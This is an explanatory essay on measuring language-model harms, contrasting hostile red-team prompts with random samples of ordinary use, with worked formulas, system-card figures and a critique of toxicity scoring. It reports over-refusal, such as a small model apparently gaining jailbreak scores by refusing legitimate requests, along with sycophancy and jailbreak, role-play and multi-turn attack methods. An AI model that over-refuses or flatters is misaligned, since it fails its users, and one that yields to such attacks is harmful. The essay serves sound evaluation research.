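# Hostile test prompts and ordinary use in measuring the harms of language models

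## Two ways to choose the prompts for a harm test

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text, called the prompt. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A prompt can be half a sentence, a question typed into a chat window, or a whole conversation along with standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The model usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless reply on one run and a harmful reply on the next.

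Developers and outside researchers measure harmful output with benchmarks. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) describes a harm benchmark as a set of text samples to feed into a model as prompts, together with a protocol for scoring the outputs. A grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, marks each output, and the share marked harmful is the harm rate.

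In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details. A language model trained for the job scored each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, or about five of the 313. They then collected 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, using the same model and grader, and 74% of the requests had at least one harmful reply.

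Even with the same prompts, the result of a harm test depends on how the tester counts. It depends at least as much on where the prompts come from.

### Antagonistic and typical usage

Rauh and colleagues at DeepMind drew the distinction in an appendix to their paper. Antagonistic usage, in their account, ranges from adversarial testing, where someone provokes the model to find its weak points, to malicious use, where someone wants the harmful output for its own sake or to do damage with it. A hostile prompt in this sense is one that a person chooses by hand because it may bring out harmful output. They distinguish it from an optimised adversarial input, which an automatic search produces by changing the text until the model fails.

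Typical usage is whatever an application's expected users ordinarily send it. A language model has no single typical usage, because a homework tutor and a coding assistant built on the same model receive quite different prompts. The application also affects what counts as harm. Rauh and colleagues point out that text acceptable in the summary of a news article may be out of place in a customer service chat. They illustrate the gap between the two kinds of usage with toxic input. Such input makes toxic output more likely, but in some applications hardly anyone sends it except to test the model.

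They left the distinction between antagonistic and typical usage out of their six main characteristics of harmful text, which include the definition of the harm, its context and who suffers it. They chose characteristics that apply to many harms, that benchmark designers do not always discuss, that help to avoid common mistakes and that overlap little with one another. The distinction did not meet the third criterion, because they judged that a designer who settles on one setup without thinking about it is unlikely to go wrong as a result. They considered either kind of benchmark useful, provided that nobody claims it covers all scenarios. They added that antagonistic testing can also make a model more robust in real use.

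The advice looks sounder than the reason for the omission. The mistake is real, but people make it when they read the result, not when they build the benchmark. Rauh and colleagues also dropped the frequency of a harm from their list, partly because a designer would notice that a harm is rare while collecting examples of it. That is true if the designer collects examples from ordinary use, but a designer who writes hostile prompts can gather many examples without finding out how rare the harm is.

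### Tone and selection

"Antagonistic" and "typical" each combine two properties of a prompt: whether it is hostile or civil, and whether the tester picked it for difficulty or drew it at random from what people send. All four combinations exist, but the two properties are easy to treat as one because testers pick most of their hostile prompts for difficulty, and random draws from most applications are presumably mostly civil.

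The familiar way to choose prompts is to pick hostile ones. Organised work of this sort is called red teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks that people had made on Anthropic's models to get harmful output.

Prompts that are not hostile can also be chosen because they are likely to make a model fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, includes a test on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially prone to error, and says that they do not represent its traffic as a whole. Angell and colleagues did something similar when they measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with 20 harmless but leading questions. Typical harmless prompts produce sycophantic replies so rarely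 that the researchers did not have enough computing power to check their method on such prompts.

Prompts chosen at random can be civil or hostile. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled uniformly from real ChatGPT conversations whose users had allowed such use. A sample like this could include both a civil request to tidy up a cover letter and a hostile request for a cruel message to a former partner. The purpose of random sampling is to include each kind of request about as often as users send it.

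Prompts from real users are not necessarily representative of ordinary use. OpenAI took its "challenging prompts" from production traffic, meaning the conversations of deployed models with their users, but it built the set around cases that its existing models had handled badly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the harassment part of this set, so it failed about 18% of the time. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's turns would break the harassment policy. This second rate is about 300 times smaller, although real users wrote the prompts behind both. OpenAI calls the smaller figure experimental and warns of sometimes significant bias. But the largest error that Williams and colleagues report for their GPT-5.4 forecasts, on an unrelated kind of misbehaviour, was a factor of 21, and an error of that size would not close the gap.

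### The harm rate as an average

Write h(x) for the chance that the model's output on input x is one the grader would mark as harmful. Angell and colleagues call this quantity query-risk; Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it elicitation probability. An input distribution P is the collection of possible inputs together with how often each occurs, so that P(x) is the share of input x. The harm rate under P is the average of h(x) with those shares as weights. For the same model and the same grader under another distribution Q, only the weights change:

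R(P) = Σ P(x) · h(x)

R(Q) = Σ Q(x) · h(x)

Suppose h is 0.2 for one input and zero for another. If the inputs are equally common, the harm rate is 10%. If the bad one makes up a thousandth of the total, the rate is 0.02%. By moving the weights a tester can get any figure between the lowest h(x) and the highest, and every one of those figures is a correct harm rate of the same unchanged model. (The same sum can run over kinds of user instead of single prompts.)

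The value of h varies enormously from one input to the next, even between sentences that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues asked several models for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at roughly one in a million. They then had another language model reword the request 25 times, without trying to make it an attack. The worst rewording raised the chance to 19%. A tester who writes every prompt in the same tidy style may therefore get the weights badly wrong even while staying on topic, which is one good reason to take the phrasing from users.

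Standing instructions are also part of the input. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported on simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which another model played users that Anthropic's policy experts had specified. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations with no standing instructions and in 94% with the instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer site. The margins of error are wide (14 and 7 percentage points), but the two ranges do not overlap.

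The value of h also depends on the grader. GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than its predecessor on hateful content, scoring 0.868 against 0.943. OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who might cause the harm, and how) and the way the tester samples. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even when the model stays the same.

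### Which prompts suit which question

Someone who wants to know whether a model *can* fail should pick difficult prompts. One reproducible harmful output is enough to show that it can, and prompts with a high h(x) are the fastest way to find one. It doesn't matter whether anyone would send the prompt in earnest. The worst-query risk, which Jones and colleagues define as the largest h(x) among n queries, suits this question. Adding a thousand easy prompts doesn't change that maximum, but it would pull an average towards zero. The Llama result suggests also running each prompt many times, because a single reply can easily miss a failure that occurs once in a few thousand replies. The search should include civil prompts when the harm needs no provocation, as with a false statement.

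For estimating *how often* a model will fail in a particular application, the suitable prompts are a random sample of what its users send. A hand-picked set cannot replace that sample. Kaur describes an extreme case in which all the harm could come from inputs that almost never appear in the test distribution Q but make up almost all of the deployment distribution P. Finding no harm on Q would then put no upper limit on harm under P, unless the tester can defend an assumption that links the two distributions.

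The number of queries matters for this question, though not for the first. If a million queries arrive in a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the service will produce one harmful reply a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk, and it can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. Very rare failures may not appear in any random sample small enough for a tester to run. Williams and colleagues, whose method relies entirely on ordinary conversations, still consider stress tests necessary for situations that are very unlikely to occur in production.

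Which of two models is *safer* can depend on the setting. Testing resistance to attack requires hostile prompts, while testing safety in everyday service requires a sample of everyday prompts. In both cases, the two models should face the same prompts. A set of prompts collected by breaking one of the models can bias the comparison against that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower refusal rates for two older models than for the new one on a fixed set of attacks, and says this is expected because the attacks were designed to break earlier models. Some of the new model's lead on such a set may come from how OpenAI built the set.

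Ordinary traffic avoids that bias. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write replies to the same kind of past conversations. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%, and no other difference was statistically significant. Differences this small take very large samples to detect. In Kaur's worked example, telling a model with a 1% harm rate from one that is half as harmful takes about twelve times as many prompts per model as ruling out the 1% rate for a single model. Challenging prompts make failures more common, so fewer prompts are needed, but they may show the wrong direction of change. Williams and colleagues found that when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change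 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replayed ordinary conversations.

Checking a repair takes more than one set of prompts. Testers have to rerun the prompts that exposed the fault, but a pass is weak evidence, since training may have taught the model little more than to recognise those wordings. New hostile prompts from a different source are a better test. OpenAI took half the attacks in its fixed sets for GPT-6 Astra from an attacking model that had not helped generate the training data.

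The tester also needs civil prompts, because a model can become safer by refusing too much. Anthropic checks for this with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in seven languages. Fable 5.1 declined none of them without standing instructions and 0.34% with the consumer site's instructions. The 0.34% applies only to requests selected for the test. Measuring how often the model refuses everyday requests would require a sample of those requests.

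## Writing and selecting hostile prompts

Testers build most sets of hostile prompts in the same sequence of steps. The tester names a harm and the policy it breaks, decides what kind of user the prompts should imitate, recruits writers and tells them what to attempt. The writers attack a model, graders label its outputs, and the tester removes duplicates and freezes the set so that later models can be tested on the same prompts. Each step affects which prompts the set contains, and therefore the harm rate.

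### Naming the harm and the user

The policy has to come first, because graders need it to judge the responses. A short category name is not enough. Until the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had a category called "violence" whose policy covered only gory content, while requests for help with violent acts belonged to another category. By OpenAI's figures, in April 2026 GPT-5.5 failed 15.4% of the tests for gory content and 2.1% of those for help with violent acts. A reader who relied on the name would have thought the model about seven times more likely to help with violence than the relevant test showed. OpenAI has since renamed the category "gore" without changing the test.

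Some policies depend on who is asking. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran separate tests for users under 18, with stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. A reply that is acceptable for an adult can break the rules for a teenager, so prompt writers need to know which kind of user they are imitating before they decide what counts as a successful attack.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark from an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks. It covers a single use case, in which an adult chats in English with a general-purpose assistant, and defines three personas: a typical user, a malicious user without much technical skill, and a vulnerable user at risk of a specific harm. The choice of persona affects both what a prompt asks for and its tone. A malicious user might want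 to hurt someone else, while a vulnerable user might ask about self-harm without any hostility. Because the personas don't show how common each kind of user is, an average over the three doesn't predict harm in use, even though one of them is called "typical".

Version 0.5 had tests for seven of its 13 hazard categories, and its makers asked people not to judge real systems by it. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which covers 12 categories and grades systems on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Grades below Excellent depend on how often a system gives unacceptable replies compared with a reference built from openly available models. That seems a sensible way to report a hostile test, because a 3% failure rate on prompts written to cause failures means little without another system's rate on the same prompts.

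### Recruiting and instructing the writers

Ganguli and colleagues asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and get it to say something harmful. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker continued from the more harmful one. This method collects failures efficiently, but it also makes conversations more harmful than an ordinary user's would be, because an ordinary user sees only one reply at each turn and can't pick the worse of two.

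The 38,961 attacks covered four types of model in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first type was a plain language model. The second was a plain language model instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling, which generates several replies and discards those that a second model scores as more harmful. The fourth was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies people prefer.

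Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew; size made little difference to the other three. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack at every size, though partly because they were evasive. The instructed models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, which surprised the researchers, because their earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that the instructions helped. A likely reason is that a person can rephrase and try again after a polite refusal, while a fixed prompt is tried only once.

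DeepMind gave participants a much narrower task when it tested Sparrow, a chatbot built to answer questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as a ban on threats and a ban on claiming to be human. They showed each participant one rule and asked them to make Sparrow break it. Participants succeeded 8% of the time.

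Working rule by rule lets the tester decide how many attempts each harm receives. In an open conversation, workers can keep trying whatever comes to mind first or works most easily, so a harm that is difficult to elicit may get few attempts and look rarer than it is. Rules also make labelling easier, because "did the model claim to be human?" is a narrower question than "was this harmful?" However, nobody tests for a harm that has no rule. A tester with enough money would do well to begin with open conversations, write rules for the unexpected harms they reveal, and then test the model against those rules.

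Recruiting experts also changes the set of prompts. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming firms, some of whose staff had experience with its policies from several earlier launches. OpenAI told them which layer of its safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary customers are not told, and asked for full transcripts so that it could reproduce anything they found. None of the four found a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Because these attackers were well informed, their failure is better evidence of robustness than failure by crowdworkers would be, but any successes would have been a poor guide to how often outsiders get through.

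### Labelling, removing duplicates and freezing the set

Attackers' ratings of their own success are weak labels, because someone who has spent ten minutes on an attack has some reason to rate it generously. Ganguli and colleagues relied on workers to rate themselves in this way, from 0 to 4. Developers now mostly use language models as graders and read a portion of the failures themselves, which helps them interpret a lower score. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a GPT-5 model did worse than its predecessor on sexually exploitative content, but that researchers who read the outputs found the policy violations to be of low severity. When one version of GPT-5.2 scored lower on a jailbreak test, OpenAI traced part of the drop to the grader.

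The tester also has to decide what the label applies to. In OpenAI's standard tests, the grader judges only the last reply in a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a different rule for simulated conversations about mental health. The grader judges every reply, and the score is the share that comply. If the model gives twenty replies and only one, in the middle of the conversation, is dangerous, it passes under the first rule and scores 95% under the second. It would score zero under a third possible rule, in which one bad reply fails the whole conversation.

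Duplicates accumulate because writers share tricks and because categories overlap. OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests in the GPT-5.6 card because of such overlap. Removing duplicates from a hostile set is right, since the tenth copy of an attack reveals almost nothing new. It would be a mistake in a random sample of ordinary use, where repetition shows how often a request occurs.

Freezing means fixing the prompts, and ideally the policy and the grader, and keeping the prompts out of training. AILuminate keeps half of its roughly 24,000 prompts private for this purpose. Two of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.4 measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. Both came from the same data as the training examples, so, as OpenAI acknowledged, they could not measure how the model would handle new attacks.

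### Selecting for difficulty

A fixed set of prompts eventually becomes too easy. StrongReject, an academic test that OpenAI adapted, inserts known jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content. In August 2025, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored between 0.995 and 0.999 on the test's four categories, where 1 is perfect. A test is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every prompt, leaving too little room in the scores to show real improvement. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI dropped the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. By GPT-5.4, it had replaced the test with attacks that develop over several turns.

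OpenAI's main test of disallowed content also became too easy. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that recent models did almost perfectly on this standard set, so it was no longer useful for detecting small changes. The company planned to stop publishing results from it and move to a harder set called Production Benchmarks. Both sets covered several languages, but the new one used conversations with many turns.

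OpenAI's description of this set has changed over time. The GPT-5 card calls the conversations "representative of production data" but also says that OpenAI designed the set to be more challenging. These statements are hard to reconcile because prompts picked for difficulty can represent only the difficult part of the traffic. By GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI was describing the set as a collection of hard cases and warning that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

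The GPT-5.4 card of March 2026 describes the conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data" and adds "with Challenging Prompts" to the title of the results table. It also introduced a second table based on a broad sample of traffic, which presumably made it hard to omit the difference between the two samples. The GPT-5.5 card of April uses the same wording.

OpenAI repeated the warning in September 2026, when it reported that GPT-6 Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across all its safety evaluations. By then the score was called the safe completion rate and covered the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI attached a similar caution to its tests for under-18s, which use some of the hardest examples from production.

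The table below gives scores for three models from the April and July cards and from an August update to GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI tested a revised version of Sol. Each score is the share of outputs that broke no policy.

| Category | GPT-5.4 (April and July) | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.5 (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.959 |
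| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.906 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.934 |
| Gore | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.708 | 0.765 |
| Sexual | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.922 |

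GPT-5.5's hate score rose from 0.868 in April to a perfect 1.000 in July. OpenAI had merged two tests between those dates, and permitted translation requests had lowered the April score. OpenAI also says that scores from different cards are not directly comparable, because it uses the latest versions of older models and because policies, graders and datasets change.

Even scores within the July table may not be comparable. Those for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match the April scores to the third decimal in all eight categories, while GPT-5.5's changed in seven of the eight. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI carried the older scores over without running those three models again. If so, the hate row shows GPT-5.4's score on the old test and GPT-5.6's on the merged one. It is safer to compare the July scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

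Some of the sets also appear to be small. Every extremism score in the table is consistent with a set of 53 conversations and between zero and five failures. If the set is that size, GPT-5.5's drop from 1.000 to 0.925 amounts to four conversations, and one changed label would shift the score by nearly two percentage points.

### How selection tilts a comparison

Choosing prompts because a model failed on them lowers that model's score, as intended, but it lowers that score more than it lowers other models' scores.

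Two models, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 candidate prompts. Each model has 100 weak spots, prompts on which it fails half the time, and it never fails on the rest. Only 40 of the weak spots are the same for both models. Both have a harm rate of 5% over the whole pool, so they are equally safe on these prompts.

The tester runs A once on all 1,000 prompts, gets about 50 failures and keeps those prompts as the benchmark. About 20 of the 50 are weak spots for B too. When both models take the new test, A fails on about 25 prompts, a harm rate of 50%, and B fails on about 10, a rate of 20%. The whole difference comes from the selection. If the tester had started with B, the result would have been reversed.

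With h(x) again standing for the chance of a harmful output on prompt x, the expected rates on the selected set are roughly:

A: Σ h_A(x)² / Σ h_A(x) = 25 / 50 = 50%

B: Σ h_A(x) · h_B(x) / Σ h_A(x) = 10 / 50 = 20%

Selection weights each prompt by A's chance of failing on it. When the two models' failures are equally concentrated, as they are here, B's figure cannot be higher than A's, and it equals A's only if the models have exactly the same weak spots.

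Model A failed on all 50 prompts when the tester chose them but on only half of them in the next run, though nobody had changed the model. A developer who had retrained A between the two runs might have credited the training with the whole improvement. Running the old model again alongside the new one prevents this mistake.

A fairness test in the GPT-5.4 card raises a related problem. It uses more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias between users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI chose the prompts to be about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, and it divides the result by 10 to estimate the bias to expect in use. In the example above, the selected set is also ten times harder than the full pool for A (50% against 5%), but only four times harder for B. Dividing B's 20% by 10 gives 2%, less than half its true rate. A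 conversion factor that is accurate for the model used to select the prompts may therefore make a newer model look fairer than it is.

Dropping prompts that *every* model passes, as OpenAI did with StrongReject, does less damage. If one model fails 20 of 1,000 prompts and another fails 10, removing 900 that neither fails raises their failure rates from 2% and 1% to 20% and 10%. The first model still fails twice as often. But a model tested later might fail some of the 900 removed prompts, and the shortened test would miss those failures.

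The largest gaps of this kind are in the fixed set of jailbreaks that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Other models wrote these attacks, so the prompts were not chosen by hand, but selection affects the results in the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of requests in a high-risk biology category, while Astra refused 97.3%. On cybersecurity requests, Sol refused 59.0% and Astra 91.5%. Half of the set came from a new attacker, which guards against rewarding Astra for practice against a familiar one, but the attacks were still aimed at Astra's predecessors.

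Some of Astra's lead is certainly real. It also did better against attackers that adapt to the replies they get, and these attackers can look for weak spots in whichever model they are attacking. On a separate test of severe biology requests, Astra's answers were safe 99.8% of the time and Sol's 94.3%. We can't tell from these figures how much of the 91-point gap on the fixed set is due to selection.

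A fair comparison of two models can use equal numbers of prompts that each model failed on, or prompts chosen without using either model's failures. A common compromise is to use prompts that an older third model failed on, but this is biased against whichever candidate is more like that model. A company's new model may well share weaknesses with its predecessors, so a benchmark built from their failures would make a competitor's model look better by comparison than it is.

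Building a test set from earlier models' failures also gives a new model an advantage, so a higher score is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, and a lower score is stronger evidence of decline. GPT-5.6 Sol's July score for gore was a drop despite any such advantage, and gore was the only category OpenAI named as an exception to otherwise similar performance. Even so, results on challenging prompts poorly predict changes in real traffic.

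### What hand-chosen prompts miss

A set of hostile prompts includes only the attacks its writers thought to try. When Ganguli and colleagues informally attacked their own models, they found that asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character worked well. The crowdworkers had not tried this in any of their tens of thousands of attacks. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers had written some 80% of those attacks, so the set mostly reflects those workers' habits.

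Prompts taken from production traffic reflect what real users think to ask rather than what prompt writers imagine, and they include users' spelling, languages and long, wandering conversations. But a conversation can enter a set of known failures only if a user, a reviewer or a classifier detected a problem, so the set will not include false statements that everyone believed.

Near-duplicates can make a set of prompts look more thorough than it is. Vidgen and colleagues produced 43,090 test items for version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark by putting many different requests into the same few sentence patterns, called templates. Templates are useful for testing whether phrasing matters, and the Phi-4 result showed that it can matter a great deal. But a hundred requests in ten phrasings each still cover only a hundred ideas. A model that mishandles one idea may fail all ten phrasings of it,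 and the margin of error has to allow for that. Removing exact copies does not help, because no two items are identical.

The most common fault in hand-written prompts is probably that they are too obvious. Someone who has just read a rule against helping with violence tends to write a request that mentions violence, so a model can pass by refusing anything that contains the word. OpenAI gave a related reason for changing how it trained GPT-5, saying that training a model either to comply or to refuse works for openly malicious requests but is brittle when the user's intent is hidden. Its later tests for self-harm and violence include conversations in which typically no single message reveals the intent, so the model has to infer it from context.

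A model can also score better on overt prompts by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, made some of its gains against jailbreaks this way, by refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards switched on, on harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

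Finally, a fixed prompt does not change in response to what the model says. In OpenAI's multi-turn tests, the attacker reads each reply and changes its approach, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. This standard is much harder to meet than an average over single prompts. If the attacks are independent, a model that withstands 99% of them has about a 37% chance of withstanding a hundred in a row.

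## Measuring how far toxic input produces toxic output

Rude language is the most obvious way to make a prompt hostile. Rauh and colleagues claim that toxic input makes toxic output more likely. There is good evidence for this when the input is text for the model to continue. When the input is an insult to a chatbot, the evidence is much weaker than the number of studies suggests, because most of them tested something else.

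### Continuing, insulting and requesting

If a model has to continue half of an abusive sentence, a toxic continuation may simply be accurate, since the model learned to predict what usually comes next. By contrast, a user who calls a chatbot a useless idiot for getting a spreadsheet formula wrong has not supplied a text to continue or asked for insults, so a toxic answer would look like retaliation. A request for abusive text can itself be civil ("could you please write something cruel about my sister?"), and a toxic reply to it is compliance.

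Toxicity classifiers do not separate hostility toward the assistant from requests for toxic text. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors over 1.5 million user messages from 2023, most of them from a site where people compare models. One was OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags toxic content. The other was a list of text patterns for insults, threats and attempts to override the model's instructions. The researchers then had a language model judge 223 messages that only the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate. Only 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked for toxic text, often by telling the model to speak as a member of some group. Even among messages that both detectors had flagged, only 35% were hostile to the assistant.

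Anyone who sorts messages like these by toxicity and then reads the replies is therefore mostly studying how models respond to requests for toxic text. A link between toxic messages and toxic replies would show that models often do what users ask, but it would not show that a rude message makes the reply rude.

### The toxicity score

Much of the research measures toxicity with the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. The service gives a short text a score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely readers are to find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Researchers commonly count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

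Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read the score as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did so on a set in which half the texts were toxic. If toxic texts make up a share π of some other collection, and both kinds of text otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, a score of s corresponds to a probability of:

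p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

When 1% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.5 has a 1% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has about an 8% chance. A threshold of 0.5 means "more likely than not" only where toxic text is as common as harmless text.

Rauh and colleagues argued against reusing the API for model output without considerable care. Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments from places such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, mainly to help human moderators. They objected that testers cannot adapt its fixed definition of toxicity to an application, and that it scores each text without context. The sentence "They should all be killed" is alarming alone but harmless after a sentence about experiments that contain a bug. A test that scores only the model's half of a passage will misjudge sentences like this.

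Their other objection is about who is harmed. The API's definition is meant to protect readers who might leave a discussion, while many benchmarks are about harm to the people a text describes. Readers may also judge a machine's words differently from a person's. For example, members of a group can reclaim a slur, but a model can't because it doesn't belong to the group. A classifier for human comments also has to weigh protection against freedom of speech, which a language model doesn't have.

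Classifier errors cast the most doubt on absolute figures. They can also distort comparisons between toxic and non-toxic prompts, because they vary by topic rather than affecting both kinds of prompt equally. Early versions of the classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues cite later work that found similar problems with reclaimed slurs and African-American English. If a prompt mentions a gay man, the continuation probably will too, and both may score high even though neither is toxic. Some of the measured link between toxic input and toxic output could therefore come from the classifier making the same error on both.

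The API also seems to be less accurate on text written by machines. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents themselves, they agreed with the API 88% of the time. On 100 texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, agreement fell to 80%, and the correlation between their judgements and the API's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but the drop matters because these experiments rely on the API to score machine text.

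Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving researchers version numbers to cite. In February 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored Gehman's prompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) and found that the average toxicity score for the same texts had fallen by 34%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by a net 49%. A developer who scored a new model in 2023 and compared it with figures published in 2020 would have credited the model with a drop in toxicity that came from the classifier.

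The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from old datasets, but testers will need another tool to score new output. The replacements also have faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and treats swearing as toxic whatever the tone. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Open models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy along with the text, which lets testers define the harm but makes the result depend on how they word the policy. Whichever tool they use, testers comparing two models have to score both with the same fixed version.

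### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues wanted to know how often a model would produce toxic text when it completed a sentence, as an autocomplete system does. They took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users linked to. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so the researchers drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of toxicity score, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1. They cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half and scored the halves separately. The first half became the prompt, and the second half showed how the human writer had continued.

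"RealToxicityPrompts" tested four models, one of them in two settings, and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. CTRL, a model that accepts a code for the kind of text to write, did so for 82% and 44% even when given the code for Wikipedia. Models also produced toxic text without a prompt. A batch of 25 unprompted texts from GPT-2 had a 33% chance of including at least one toxic text.

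The figure of 50% does not measure how often innocent text leads these models to produce toxic output, because the non-toxic prompts came from a sample that favoured toxic sentences. Half of the full sentences scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, but only 21,744 of the first halves, which served as prompts, did. So at least 27,000 of the 77,272 non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are the clean beginnings of toxic sentences. Among the prompts that led every model to write something highly toxic, the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

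The same sampling complicates the comparison with human writers. In the original sentences, the toxicity of the two halves was almost uncorrelated (r = −0.08), which Gehman and colleagues took to mean that toxicity is usually confined to one half. But selecting sentences by their overall toxicity lowers the correlation, so it doesn't support the conclusion that models follow toxic words with more toxic words and people don't.

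Suppose that in ordinary web text 2% of first halves and 2% of second halves of sentences are toxic, with no connection between them. Out of 10,000 sentences, 4 will be toxic in both halves, 196 only in the first, 196 only in the second, and 9,604 in neither. A researcher who wants half the sample to be toxic keeps all 396 sentences with at least one toxic half and picks 396 of the clean ones. This selection creates a correlation of about −0.31 between the halves, because a toxic sentence with a clean first half must have a toxic second half.

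Gehman's sampling was broadly similar, with four bands instead of two, and the correlation was much closer to zero than −0.31. Toxic beginnings may well make toxic endings more likely in ordinary web text, and if so, a model trained on such text would be right to predict one from the other. The sampling distortion doesn't affect the model's own continuations, because nobody chose the sentences according to what a model would write.

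### From "at least once in 25" to a rate

Someone using autocomplete or a chatbot usually sees one output at a time, so "at least once in 25" greatly exaggerates what that person will meet. If every prompt had the same chance h of a toxic continuation, the share of prompts with at least one in 25 would be:

A = 1 − (1 − h)²⁵

and therefore:

h = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/25)

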